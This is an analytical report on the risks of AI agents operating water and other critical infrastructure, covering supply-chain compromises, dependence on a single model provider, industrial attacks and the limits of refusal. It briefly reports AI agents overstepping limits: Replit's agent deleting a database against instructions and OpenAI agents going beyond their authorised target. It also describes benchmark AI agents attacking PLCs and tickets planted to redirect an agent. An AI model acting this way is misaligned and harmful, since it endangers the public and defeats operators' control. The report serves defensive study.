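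The attack on LiteLLM gave the model no chance to stop it. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner that ran during their build process. The malicious code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

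PyPI blocked the package within hours. A programming mistake had caused the malicious code to launch copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory, which led the developer to investigate. If the water utility had installed that version on the agent's machine, the thieves could have taken the agent's credentials and used them to send orders to the pumps. The model's alignment would not have prevented this because the orders would not have gone through the model.

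Attackers can also reach an agent through add-ons, which give it new tools. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on an unofficial add-on that let agents send email through the service Postmark. It worked properly for 15 versions, then an update made it send a copy of every email to an outside address. The theft required only permission to send email, which the add-on already needed to do its job. In early 2026 Koi also reported more than 300 malicious add-ons in the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can often read its files and run commands. Many of them tried to get users to install password-stealing software. Koi sells protection against such software, so it benefits when customers worry about it.

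In the XZ, Amazon Q and LiteLLM compromises, the attackers' programming mistakes helped limit the damage. A utility can't count on such mistakes, because an attacker who tests more thoroughly will make fewer.

### Which defences would have worked

Signatures have the same limit for updates as for model weights. They did not stop the SolarWinds or XZ backdoors, because in both cases the legitimate signer signed the malicious version. M.E.Doc's attackers seem to have had its update-signing keys, according to *NotPetya*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Signatures still matter, because without them an attacker would only need to intercept the download.

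With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a program that is identical to the last bit, so several parties can build it separately and compare the results. Such a comparison would have exposed the Orion backdoor, unless the attackers had taken over every build server involved. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results.

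Two people who built XZ from the release archive would have got matching copies, both with the backdoor. They would have found a difference only by comparing the archive with the public repository, or their copies with a program built from the repository. Arch Linux, another distributor, switched to building XZ from the repository on the day Freund raised the alarm. Rebuilding would not have helped with Amazon Q because the malicious text was in the source code.

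The table compares these checks with waiting before installing an update. The delays run from the first malicious release to the warning or removal, and some are approximate.

| Case | Would checking the signature have stopped it? | Would an independent rebuild from the repository have exposed it? | Delay needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | No, if the attackers had the keys | Only if the stored source was clean | More than ten weeks |
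| SolarWinds Orion | No | Yes | More than eight months |
| XZ Utils | No | Yes | About five weeks |
| Amazon Q | No | No | About a week |
| LiteLLM | No, the attackers could publish as the project | Yes, the malicious code was not in the repository | About a day |

Waiting one or two weeks to install updates would have protected users of both AI tools, but it would not have been enough in any of the older cases. The sources disagree about M.E.Doc. Idaho National Laboratory says NotPetya arrived with the 22 June update and lay dormant for five days, in which case a week's delay would have protected Maersk. The server logs in Talos's account are better evidence, and they show that the attackers sent NotPetya on 27 June through a backdoor first distributed in April. A customer who always waited a week would by then have installed the April and May versions, and the backdoor with them.

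Delaying an update also works only if someone else installs it sooner and examines it. If every customer waited two weeks, an attack detectable only on customers' machines would be discovered two weeks later. The backdoor in Orion stayed dormant for up to two weeks, so a short trial on a test machine could have missed it.

Staged updates, which go to a few machines first, are good at catching an update that crashes computers, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024. They can miss a dormant backdoor, because the installation appears successful. Staging would not have stopped NotPetya either, because the malware could spread through Maersk's whole network from one infected server.

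A bill of materials lists every component in a piece of software, with its version. It helps organisations check whether they are affected once an attack is discovered. When the warning about LiteLLM came out, many organisations had to find out whether they used it, since other packages can install it without the programmer asking. With an up-to-date list, they could have searched for the two version numbers in minutes. The list would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the malicious versions would have appeared in it as ordinary entries. For an AI agent, the list would also have to include the model and its add-ons, some of which users may have installed themselves.

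Waiting to install updates is risky because most of them fix real problems. In March 2017, three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for some of the Windows holes that the attack used. An operator can install urgent security fixes quickly and let everything else wait, but then an attacker has a reason to make a malicious update look urgent. Jia Tan did something similar with XZ. When the first backdoored release caused memory errors, they published a second one with an updated backdoor and said it fixed the errors. An account that had helped them earlier came back to ask Debian to adopt it.

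## Dependence on a few model providers

The NotPetya malware spread so widely because most Ukrainian businesses used the same accounting program. Companies that rent a language model also share a supplier, and they depend on it more closely because the model runs on the supplier's computers rather than their own.

### How a provider serves a model

The provider loads the same weights onto many servers. The water utility's software sends the utility's instructions for the agent, along with tank levels and tickets, over the internet to the provider's programming interface, or API, and gets text back. The provider may add instructions that the utility can't see, and may also run classifiers, smaller models that block certain requests or answers.

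The provider can change any of this without the utility installing anything. Customers can often request a particular dated release of the model, known as "pinning" a version, but providers eventually retire old releases. A provider can also limit a customer's usage or close the account.

The utility could therefore lose its pump agent, or end up with a different one, in several ways:

- The provider's servers or network fail.
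- The provider releases a faulty update.
- An intruder at the provider changes the weights, the hidden instructions or the classifiers.
- A court or government orders the provider to withdraw the model.
- The provider and the customer fall out over money, terms or politics.

An outage, an order or a dispute usually leaves the utility with no agent, but after a bad update or an intrusion, the agent may keep running and behave differently.

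### Twenty utilities and one model

If twenty utilities each run a separate system, and each system has an independent 5% chance per year of being compromised, then on average one utility is compromised each year (20 × 0.05 = 1). If all twenty instead rent the same model, and an attacker has a 5% chance per year of taking it over, the average is still one per year. But now all twenty are compromised together in one year out of twenty, on average, and none are in the other years.

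| | Twenty separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number compromised per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of a year with five or more | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance of a year with all twenty | About 1 in 10²⁶ | 5%, or one year in twenty |

In the shared case, one cause makes many supposedly separate systems fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The risk is easy to underestimate because nineteen years out of twenty pass without such a failure.

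If twenty dry towns are twenty times as bad as one, the two arrangements do equal damage in the long run. But a single dry town can borrow water tankers and repair crews from its neighbours, which it can't do if they are dry too. If damage grew with the square of the number of towns that are dry at once, for example, twenty dry towns would be 400 times as bad as one. The average damage per year would then be 1.95 units with separate systems and 20 units (0.05 × 400) with the shared model.

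Real utilities are never fully independent, since many use the same operating systems and contractors. A compromised provider also wouldn't necessarily harm all twenty, because some may limit the agent to giving advice. The 5% figure is invented, so the arithmetic shows how sharing a provider changes the pattern of failures, but not how often they happen.

Utilities that share a model also share its weaknesses, even if nobody breaks into the provider. An attacker who writes a maintenance ticket that fools one utility's agent can send the same ticket to the others.

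### When one supplier fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Six days later CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the crashed computers were back online.

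On 20 October 2025 a software fault at Amazon Web Services left one of its main databases in northern Virginia without a working network address. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but other services that relied on the database kept failing, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, Signal and some British banks, among others. Such an outage would also take down a model provider that rents its servers from the cloud company.

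The ground stop of 13 November 2026, which halted departures across the United States, began with one router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and involved neither an attack nor AI. The contractor L3Harris, which owns and maintains the FAA's telecommunications network, was installing the router to connect old equipment with new. The router made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overwhelmed older parts of the network, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026). Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The problem sometimes affected both the primary and backup lines that controllers used, as the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reported, so the backups helped less than they should have.

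The FAA ordered a stop to departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time, 18 minutes after the trouble began, and reopened the airspace at 8:15 p.m., according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Airlines needed much longer to get their planes and crews back in place. Travel Noire reports over 18,000 cancelled flights in three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers, though the ground stop did not cause every cancellation.

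The people involved disagree about the cause. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. This flooded a backup copper line with messages and exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it "our vendor's error" but admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

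Duffy wants to replace L3Harris, but he says he can't cancel a network that the company owns and the FAA relies on. He also told senators that changing contractors could add risk. A utility that has built its operations around one model provider could have the same trouble replacing it.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the network failed, and all landed safely, partly because some radio and radar kept working. The FAA could also limit the problem by keeping other planes on the ground. A water utility has similar leeway while its tanks last. A power grid has much less, because generation has to match demand from second to second.

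### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Customers have already lost access to AI models because of a legal order. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a locked-down version of Mythos 5, designed to block malicious use of its cybersecurity abilities (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). The order was aimed at access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort customers by nationality, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Even a US utility with only American staff would have lost access.

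The government treated the models as a matter of national security. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, according to Pygas's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day.

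Fable 5 came back with a new classifier in front of it. Anthropic warned that the classifier might block some legitimate coding tasks and capped subscribers' use of the model until 7 July, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A group called BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many requests now went to an older model, but nobody has independently verified this. Even if the weights were identical, an operator would have had to retest its agent before trusting it.

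The suspension probably did little harm to critical systems. Both models had been out for only a few days, so few companies had likely come to depend on them, and customers could presumably use an older Claude model. An order to suspend a model that had been running pumps for two years could do more harm.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was about whether a customer can trust a provider that disagrees with it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and said Claude was not reliable enough for the second. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

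The Pentagon's justification was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A provider can technically do this to a model it hosts. But the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after handing it over. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

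On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a broader law. Because Anthropic was willing and able to train its restrictions into Claude before handing it over, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

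The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This describes dependence accurately, but it applies to nearly every supplier of online software. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, on the majority's reasoning, the government could exclude a company merely because it can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

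The government cut off its own agencies' access to Claude, whereas the Pentagon had feared that Anthropic would cut it off. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. An operator that relies on a single model should therefore ask who can order the operator to stop using the model, as well as who can switch the model off.

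### Is a large provider safer than a small utility?

A large provider can afford a full-time security team, which a small utility often can't. Gulf News contrasts a company like Google, which could strengthen its defences against AI-driven attacks, with water-treatment systems, where patching and building defences can take years. A provider can also fix a weakness for all its customers on the same day, whereas if twenty utilities had to fix it themselves, some would probably still be vulnerable a year later.

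This is a good argument, and the earlier arithmetic shows its limits. If moving to a shared provider cuts the yearly chance of compromise from 5% to 0.5%, the average falls from one compromised utility per year to one every ten years. All twenty still fail together, but on average only once in 200 years. If damage grows with the square of the number of towns affected, the average yearly damage is 2 units, about the same as the 1.95 units for separate systems. On that assumption, the provider has to be about a tenth as likely to be compromised as a single utility to keep average damage the same.

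It is unknown whether providers are that much safer. They are better defended, but they are also more attractive targets, as SolarWinds was. Fast central updates can also do harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of machines through the channel that normally delivers their protection.

### What an operator can do

Each of the usual remedies works against some of these problems and fails against others.

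| Problem | Second provider | Local copy of a model | Pinned version | Manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Helps, unless both use the same cloud | Helps | No help | Helps |
| Faulty update | Helps once staff notice | Helps, since the utility decides when to update | Helps | Helps once staff notice |
| Intruder at the provider | Helps once staff notice | Helps, unless the copy was already altered | Little help | Helps once staff notice |
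| Legal order | Helps if the order spares the second provider | Depends on the order | No help | Helps |
| Dispute | Helps | Depends on the licence | No help | Helps |

Suppose ten of the twenty utilities move to a second provider, and each provider has an independent 5% chance of compromise each year. All twenty utilities would then fail together about once in 400 years. At least ten would fail about once in ten years, twice as often as before, and the average would still be one utility failure per year. Splitting customers between providers therefore makes the largest failures much rarer without reducing the average number of utilities that fail.

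A single utility can also use two providers. Keeping one in reserve protects it well against outages, but it would have no reason to switch if an intruder quietly altered the main model. It could instead require both models to agree before a pump starts or stops. An intruder would then have to compromise both models to send a harmful command, though compromising either would be enough to block a necessary command. Both models may also make the same mistake if they receive the same false reading from a tank gauge.

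With a local copy, the utility no longer needs the provider's servers or permission for each request. Customers can sometimes get this kind of separation from a commercial provider, as with Claude Gov. But a utility that runs its own copy has to protect the servers and install updates itself, which small utilities are often bad at. Local copies of the same open-weight model also share any backdoor in its weights, so a common-mode failure is still possible.

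Pinning a model version takes little effort and gives the utility time to test a new version before switching. But the provider enforces the pin, and the utility can't check whether an intruder has replaced the weights. The pin also may not cover the classifiers around the model. A utility that stays on an old version for too long also keeps weaknesses that the provider has already fixed in newer ones.

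Manual operation protects against the most kinds of failure because it needs no model. A simple float switch, which starts the pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is full, would keep water in the pipes without a person at every pump, though the electricity bill would be higher than under the agent's plan. The staff have to know how to run the system this way, and the only reliable way to find out whether they do is to turn the agent off now and then. A one-afternoon drill would test them for an outage about as long as the ground stop, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, and an outage that long could include night shifts, holidays and a broken pump.

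## From a compromised controller to physical damage

An attacker who can send commands to a pump or a heater causes damage only if the equipment carries them out for long enough to leave its safe range. Engineers built barriers to keep equipment within that range long before hacking was a concern, because sensors fail, valves stick and operators make mistakes.

### Barriers between a command and harm

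The water utility's pumps are fairly forgiving, so consider a heated pressure vessel at a chemical plant. An attacker orders the heater to full power and leaves it there. Several things can still prevent an explosion, roughly in this order:

1. The PLC's own program may override the order, for example by switching the heater off above a set temperature.
2. An alarm sounds, and an operator cuts the heater from the control room or walks over and turns it off by hand.
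3. The safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, cuts the heater's power at a higher limit.
4. A relief valve opens. A spring holds it shut until the pressure inside pushes harder than the spring, so it needs no computer.
5. The heater may be too weak to burst the vessel, or so slow that somebody notices in time.

Power grids also have protective relays, devices that detect a dangerous current and open a circuit breaker, usually within a fraction of a second.

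An attacker can defeat some of these barriers with software. Someone who can rewrite the PLC's program can delete the override, and false readings can keep the alarm silent. The attacker can also reach the safety system if any network path leads to it. No message can hold a spring-loaded relief valve shut, but the valve may be too small for an attack because engineers sized it for the accidents they foresaw. It also can't prevent harm that doesn't involve excess pressure, such as too much chlorine in drinking water.

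### Stuxnet, Ukraine and TRITON

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. A first version was circulating by 2007, and traces of the project go back to 2005. Its makers needed to know which Siemens controllers ran the centrifuges and how the centrifuges were arranged. The later version sped the centrifuges up and slowed them down for less than an hour at a time, weeks apart, while showing the control room recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The attackers limited the damage because destroying many machines at once would have revealed the sabotage. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

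On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Lee, Assante and Conway, who analysed the attack for the US electricity industry in 2016, concluded that the intruders had been in the networks for at least six months. The attackers also damaged the devices that carry remote commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. They could do this because the companies' staff still knew how to run the substations without computers.

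The next attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. The attackers had spent months in the network before malware now called Industroyer sent the commands itself, using the protocols of the substation equipment. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour.

Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the attackers meant the blackout to lead to physical damage. The malware had a component for disabling protective relays. In his account, engineers hurrying to restore power would then have had no protection against dangerous currents, which could have wrecked equipment and made the outage last much longer than an hour. The component failed because the attackers had written the relays' network addresses incorrectly.

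The 2017 TRITON attack targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers had probably been in the company's network since 2014. They reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and put malware on the controllers. Each controller compares the results of several processors to check for faults. In August 2017 the results did not match, and the controllers shut the plant down, as designed. Nobody was hurt, and the plant lost about a week of production.

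The security company Mandiant, which investigated, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident, exposing themselves before they had finished. With the safety system under their control, they could have then attacked the ordinary controllers, leaving only the operators, the relief valves and the limits of the process to prevent physical damage. The safety controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows it.

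### What the attacks since December 2025 damaged

Gaining access to a plant is different from damaging it, though recent headlines often treat the two as the same. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that they had ruined the software on industrial devices at the farms. Engineers had to repair or replace the devices, and the grid operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. The attackers also tried to wipe the heating plant's computers, but nobody lost power or heat.

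WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* summarises Dragos's investigation of a less successful intrusion, at a water utility near Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to write tools, attack passwords and move through the office network. Claude identified a gateway to the plant's control systems as a valuable target and looked for a way through. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised any operational system. Dragos also saw no new attack techniques, only faster use of public ones.

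In the United States, attackers have disrupted PLCs since at least March 2026. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from six agencies, the controllers belonged to water, energy and government facilities and were directly reachable from the internet. The attackers connected with the manufacturer's ordinary configuration software and altered what operators saw on their screens. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

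A July update to the advisory described a more worrying incident, according to IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026). At one US victim, the attackers changed a PLC's program to disable its safety shutdown and alarm functions, so that unsafe conditions could develop without triggering an automatic shutdown or alerting an operator.

The largest of the water attacks came four days later. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). The clearest physical effect was in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, where the well and the treatment plant stopped and the city asked residents to minimize water use. Staff needed roughly 90 minutes to bring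 the plant back under manual control, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept services running manually. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine more systems, again without any effect on public health.

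*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI alert from the same week, may describe the same attackers. It reports that attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked utilities out of their own equipment and sometimes stopped it. This crude method takes far less knowledge than steering a process towards damage. The alert adds that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker could reuse what had worked on the first.

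The public evidence does not fully support some claims about these months. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) mentions pressure loss and flooding at utilities in at least seven states, which is more than officials in Minnesota and Michigan have described. In Britain, a minister confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" in July. The claims that the generator was offline for four days and that Iranian hackers were responsible come from a newspaper's sources, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The incident had no noticeable effect on the country's power supply.

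Nobody has publicly attributed any of the physical effects in 2026 to AI, but attackers do use it to prepare attacks. In August the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned of AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. The NSA and its partner agencies think the attackers are testing their methods and getting ready to cause disruption. The advisory reports reconnaissance and access, but no physical damage.

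### How far an AI agent gets by itself

Stuxnet's makers needed years of preparation to turn access into damage at one particular plant. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can now work out such an attack on the spot. It connected four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated processes. One was a tank with a protected level, and another was a heater with automatic temperature control. In the other two, the attacker had to get two linked variables into the wrong range at the same time.

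The agent could already reach the controller over the network. It had the controller's address, information about the process, the harmful goal and some current readings. It had no information about which protocol the controller used, which stored value moved which piece of equipment, or what the controller's program did. It could take up to 100 actions within an hour, and nobody approved its steps. An attack counted as successful only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds, according to records the agent could not alter.

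Five models made 240 attempts in all, three for each combination of model, controller and process.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

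Most failures came at the first or last step. In 98 attempts, the agent could not read data from the controller, almost always on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi models. Agents that could read data could nearly always write it too, because the researchers had left the controllers writable. In another 62 attempts, the agent changed a relevant value but could not hold the process in the harmful state, because the control program kept pushing it back or the variables moved against each other.

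GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, at least once on every combination of controller and process, while the other four models each succeeded in between five and 15. Because the models differed so much, the overall success rate of 31% is a poor guide to what a particular attacker could do. It also counts refusals as failures, so it partly measures the models' willingness to take part.

In the simulated heater, agents got around the protection because the harmful state began above 130°C but emergency cooling started only above 135°C. Of the 36 attempts that changed a relevant value in this process, 20 succeeded. In the process that combined level and temperature, the protection reacted to a high level by adjusting the inlet and the drain but not the heater, so 19 of 34 agents could keep both level and temperature too high.

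A successful attack in PLCBench might not cause an accident in a real plant. The processes were simulated, so no equipment broke, and no operator was watching. The protection ran on the controller under attack, with no separate safety system or relief valve. In a real plant, engineers usually set emergency limits below the point where equipment fails, so holding a vessel just under the limit for half a minute might only spoil a batch.

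The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton began its tests at an earlier stage of the attack, outside the plant network. The company reported the tests itself, on 6 October 2026, and sells a product for misdirecting AI attackers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. It built an isolated imitation of a factory in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, it used two leading models that it declined to name. Operators gave the models the boundaries of the networks and general directions, but no technical documents.

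Booz Allen says the models met all eight of its objectives. In one run, they went from breaching the outer network to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped its protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal protocols. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but more slowly.

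The most instructive test involved the software that operators use to monitor and control the plant. The models first altered the wrong version of the operators' display, noticed that nothing had changed, and then found the right one. They also found a gateway with open, trusted connections to fourteen devices, including every PLC they had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could command the machines and change what the operators saw at the same time.

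The models had to get human approval before each exploit and each action with a physical effect. A real attacker would drop that rule and might be faster, but the people giving approval may also have prevented mistakes that would have ended an attack early. Some defences worked for a time. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run. The count of eight objectives met doesn't give a success rate, and the company calls the results preliminary. PLCBench is better evidence because it includes repeated attempts and published failures, but it covers only the last part of an attack.

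### When the plant's own AI is the way in

Taking over an AI agent with authority over a plant gives an attacker much the same access as controlling the gateway in Booz Allen's test would have. The agent also has some information about the process that the gateway lacked, such as which setting opens which valve and how quickly a tank fills.

| Step | From outside the plant | Through the plant's own agent |
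|---|---|---|
| Get onto the plant network | Months or years in the best-known attacks, much less for an exposed PLC | Skipped |
| Communicate with the controller | Stopped 98 of 240 attempts in PLCBench | Skipped |
| Learn which setting does what | Trial and error, or stolen documents | Mostly skipped |
| Find a harmful action that the process will not correct | Difficult | Easier |
| Deceive the operators | Requires false displays | Easier if they rely on the agent's reports |
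| Defeat a separate safety system | A second break-in | Still a second break-in |
| Overcome relief valves and physical limits | Not possible with commands alone | The same |

How many steps an attacker can skip depends on the type of compromise. Someone who replaces the model can use its connections and its knowledge of the plant. Someone who plants an instruction gets both only if the agent follows it. Someone who steals the agent's password can use its connections directly but not its knowledge, although the password may also give access to the plant's records. Someone who falsifies a gauge reading can't issue commands and has to trick the agent into issuing a harmful one.

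Two more experiments in PLCBench suggest how much this head start helps. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a single common protocol and a software controller, all 60 attempts changed a relevant value, compared with 57% on the real PLCs. Half of the 60 then reached the harmful state, about the same share as among the attempts on real PLCs that had changed a relevant value. Easier access therefore helped agents change relevant values but did not make those changes more likely to cause harm. But in a separate comparison on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, showing agents more of the process's internal readings raised the share of relevant changes that led to lasting harm from 44% to 64%.

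The main obstacle for GPT 5.5, the best model, was getting access. It succeeded in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it had changed a relevant value. If that rate held in a real process with no independent protection, a hostile model that started with the agent's connections would rarely fail. The tested models were trying to do harm, whereas an aligned agent would do it only if it mistook the harmful action for a legitimate one. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating detailed plant data from permission to change settings. An agent that runs a plant needs both, so following that advice is hard without giving the agent less to do.

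A separate safety system would still protect the plant, as long as it really is separate. TRITON shows that a workstation on the wrong network can be enough to end that separation. The Siemens models in the NSA's warning include safety controllers, some of which can run the ordinary program and the safety program on the same device. An operator who, for convenience, lets an agent adjust alarm limits or read and write safety settings removes the separation even if there is no attacker.

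Of the barriers to physical damage, staff are the one most at risk from the adoption of AI. In Ukraine and Minnesota, people restored service by going to the equipment and working it by hand. *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CISA and its foreign partners now advise operators to plan and practise manual operation, so that essential services can continue while cut off from other networks. A utility that buys an AI agent to reduce its night staff may have nobody within 90 minutes of the pump to do this.

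The FBI and its partners advise operators to keep a controller's key switch in the "run" position, which prevents remote changes to the program, and to turn it only during an update. But an agent meant to improve the control program at any time needs the key left out of "run", as it was at the plant that TRITON attacked. Keeping the key in "run" also may not protect the values that the program works with, and the agents in PLCBench changed only those values.

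## How far refusal and intent-checking help

A PLC carries out almost any valid command that its program allows, because it cannot check who sent the command or why. An AI agent can consider both before it acts. If a maintenance ticket tells the water utility's agent to add ten times the usual dose of chlorine, the agent can recognise that this would poison people and refuse. An attacker who has reached the agent must therefore deceive it or bypass it.

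Alignment is a defence that covers some cases other barriers miss. Engineers size a relief valve for the accidents they foresee, but an aligned model can object to a harmful order that nobody thought to write a rule against. It can do this only if it receives the order and knows enough to see that something is wrong.

### What an agent can check

Refusing harmful acts works well against the chlorine order, no matter who sent it. It does little against a ticket that asks the agent to drain tank B tonight for an inspection, because utilities do sometimes drain tanks for inspection.

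The agent can also consider where the instruction came from. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from third parties should not redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule. But the utility may have connected the agent to the ticket system so that it would act on tickets. The agent then can't dismiss all of them and has to work out which ones come from someone authorized to drain a tank.

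The model can also compare the request with the utility's purpose. If draining tank B would leave too little water to fight a fire, the request conflicts with that purpose, even if a real employee sent it.

Finally, the agent can ask for confirmation before taking a step it can't undo. This helps even when the agent suspects nothing, provided the question reaches someone other than the attacker. If the agent asks by replying to the ticket, an attacker who wrote the ticket can approve the step.

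All of these are learned tendencies, and a model might not act on them. Replit's agent deleted a database despite an instruction to wait for approval. Newer models seem to do better. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

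### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Most published measurements concern the ranking of sources. A tester plants instructions in material an agent will read, then counts how often the agent follows them.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks automatically. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks on average, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct attacks. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Astra had practised against this kind of attack, and an attacker using different methods might do better.

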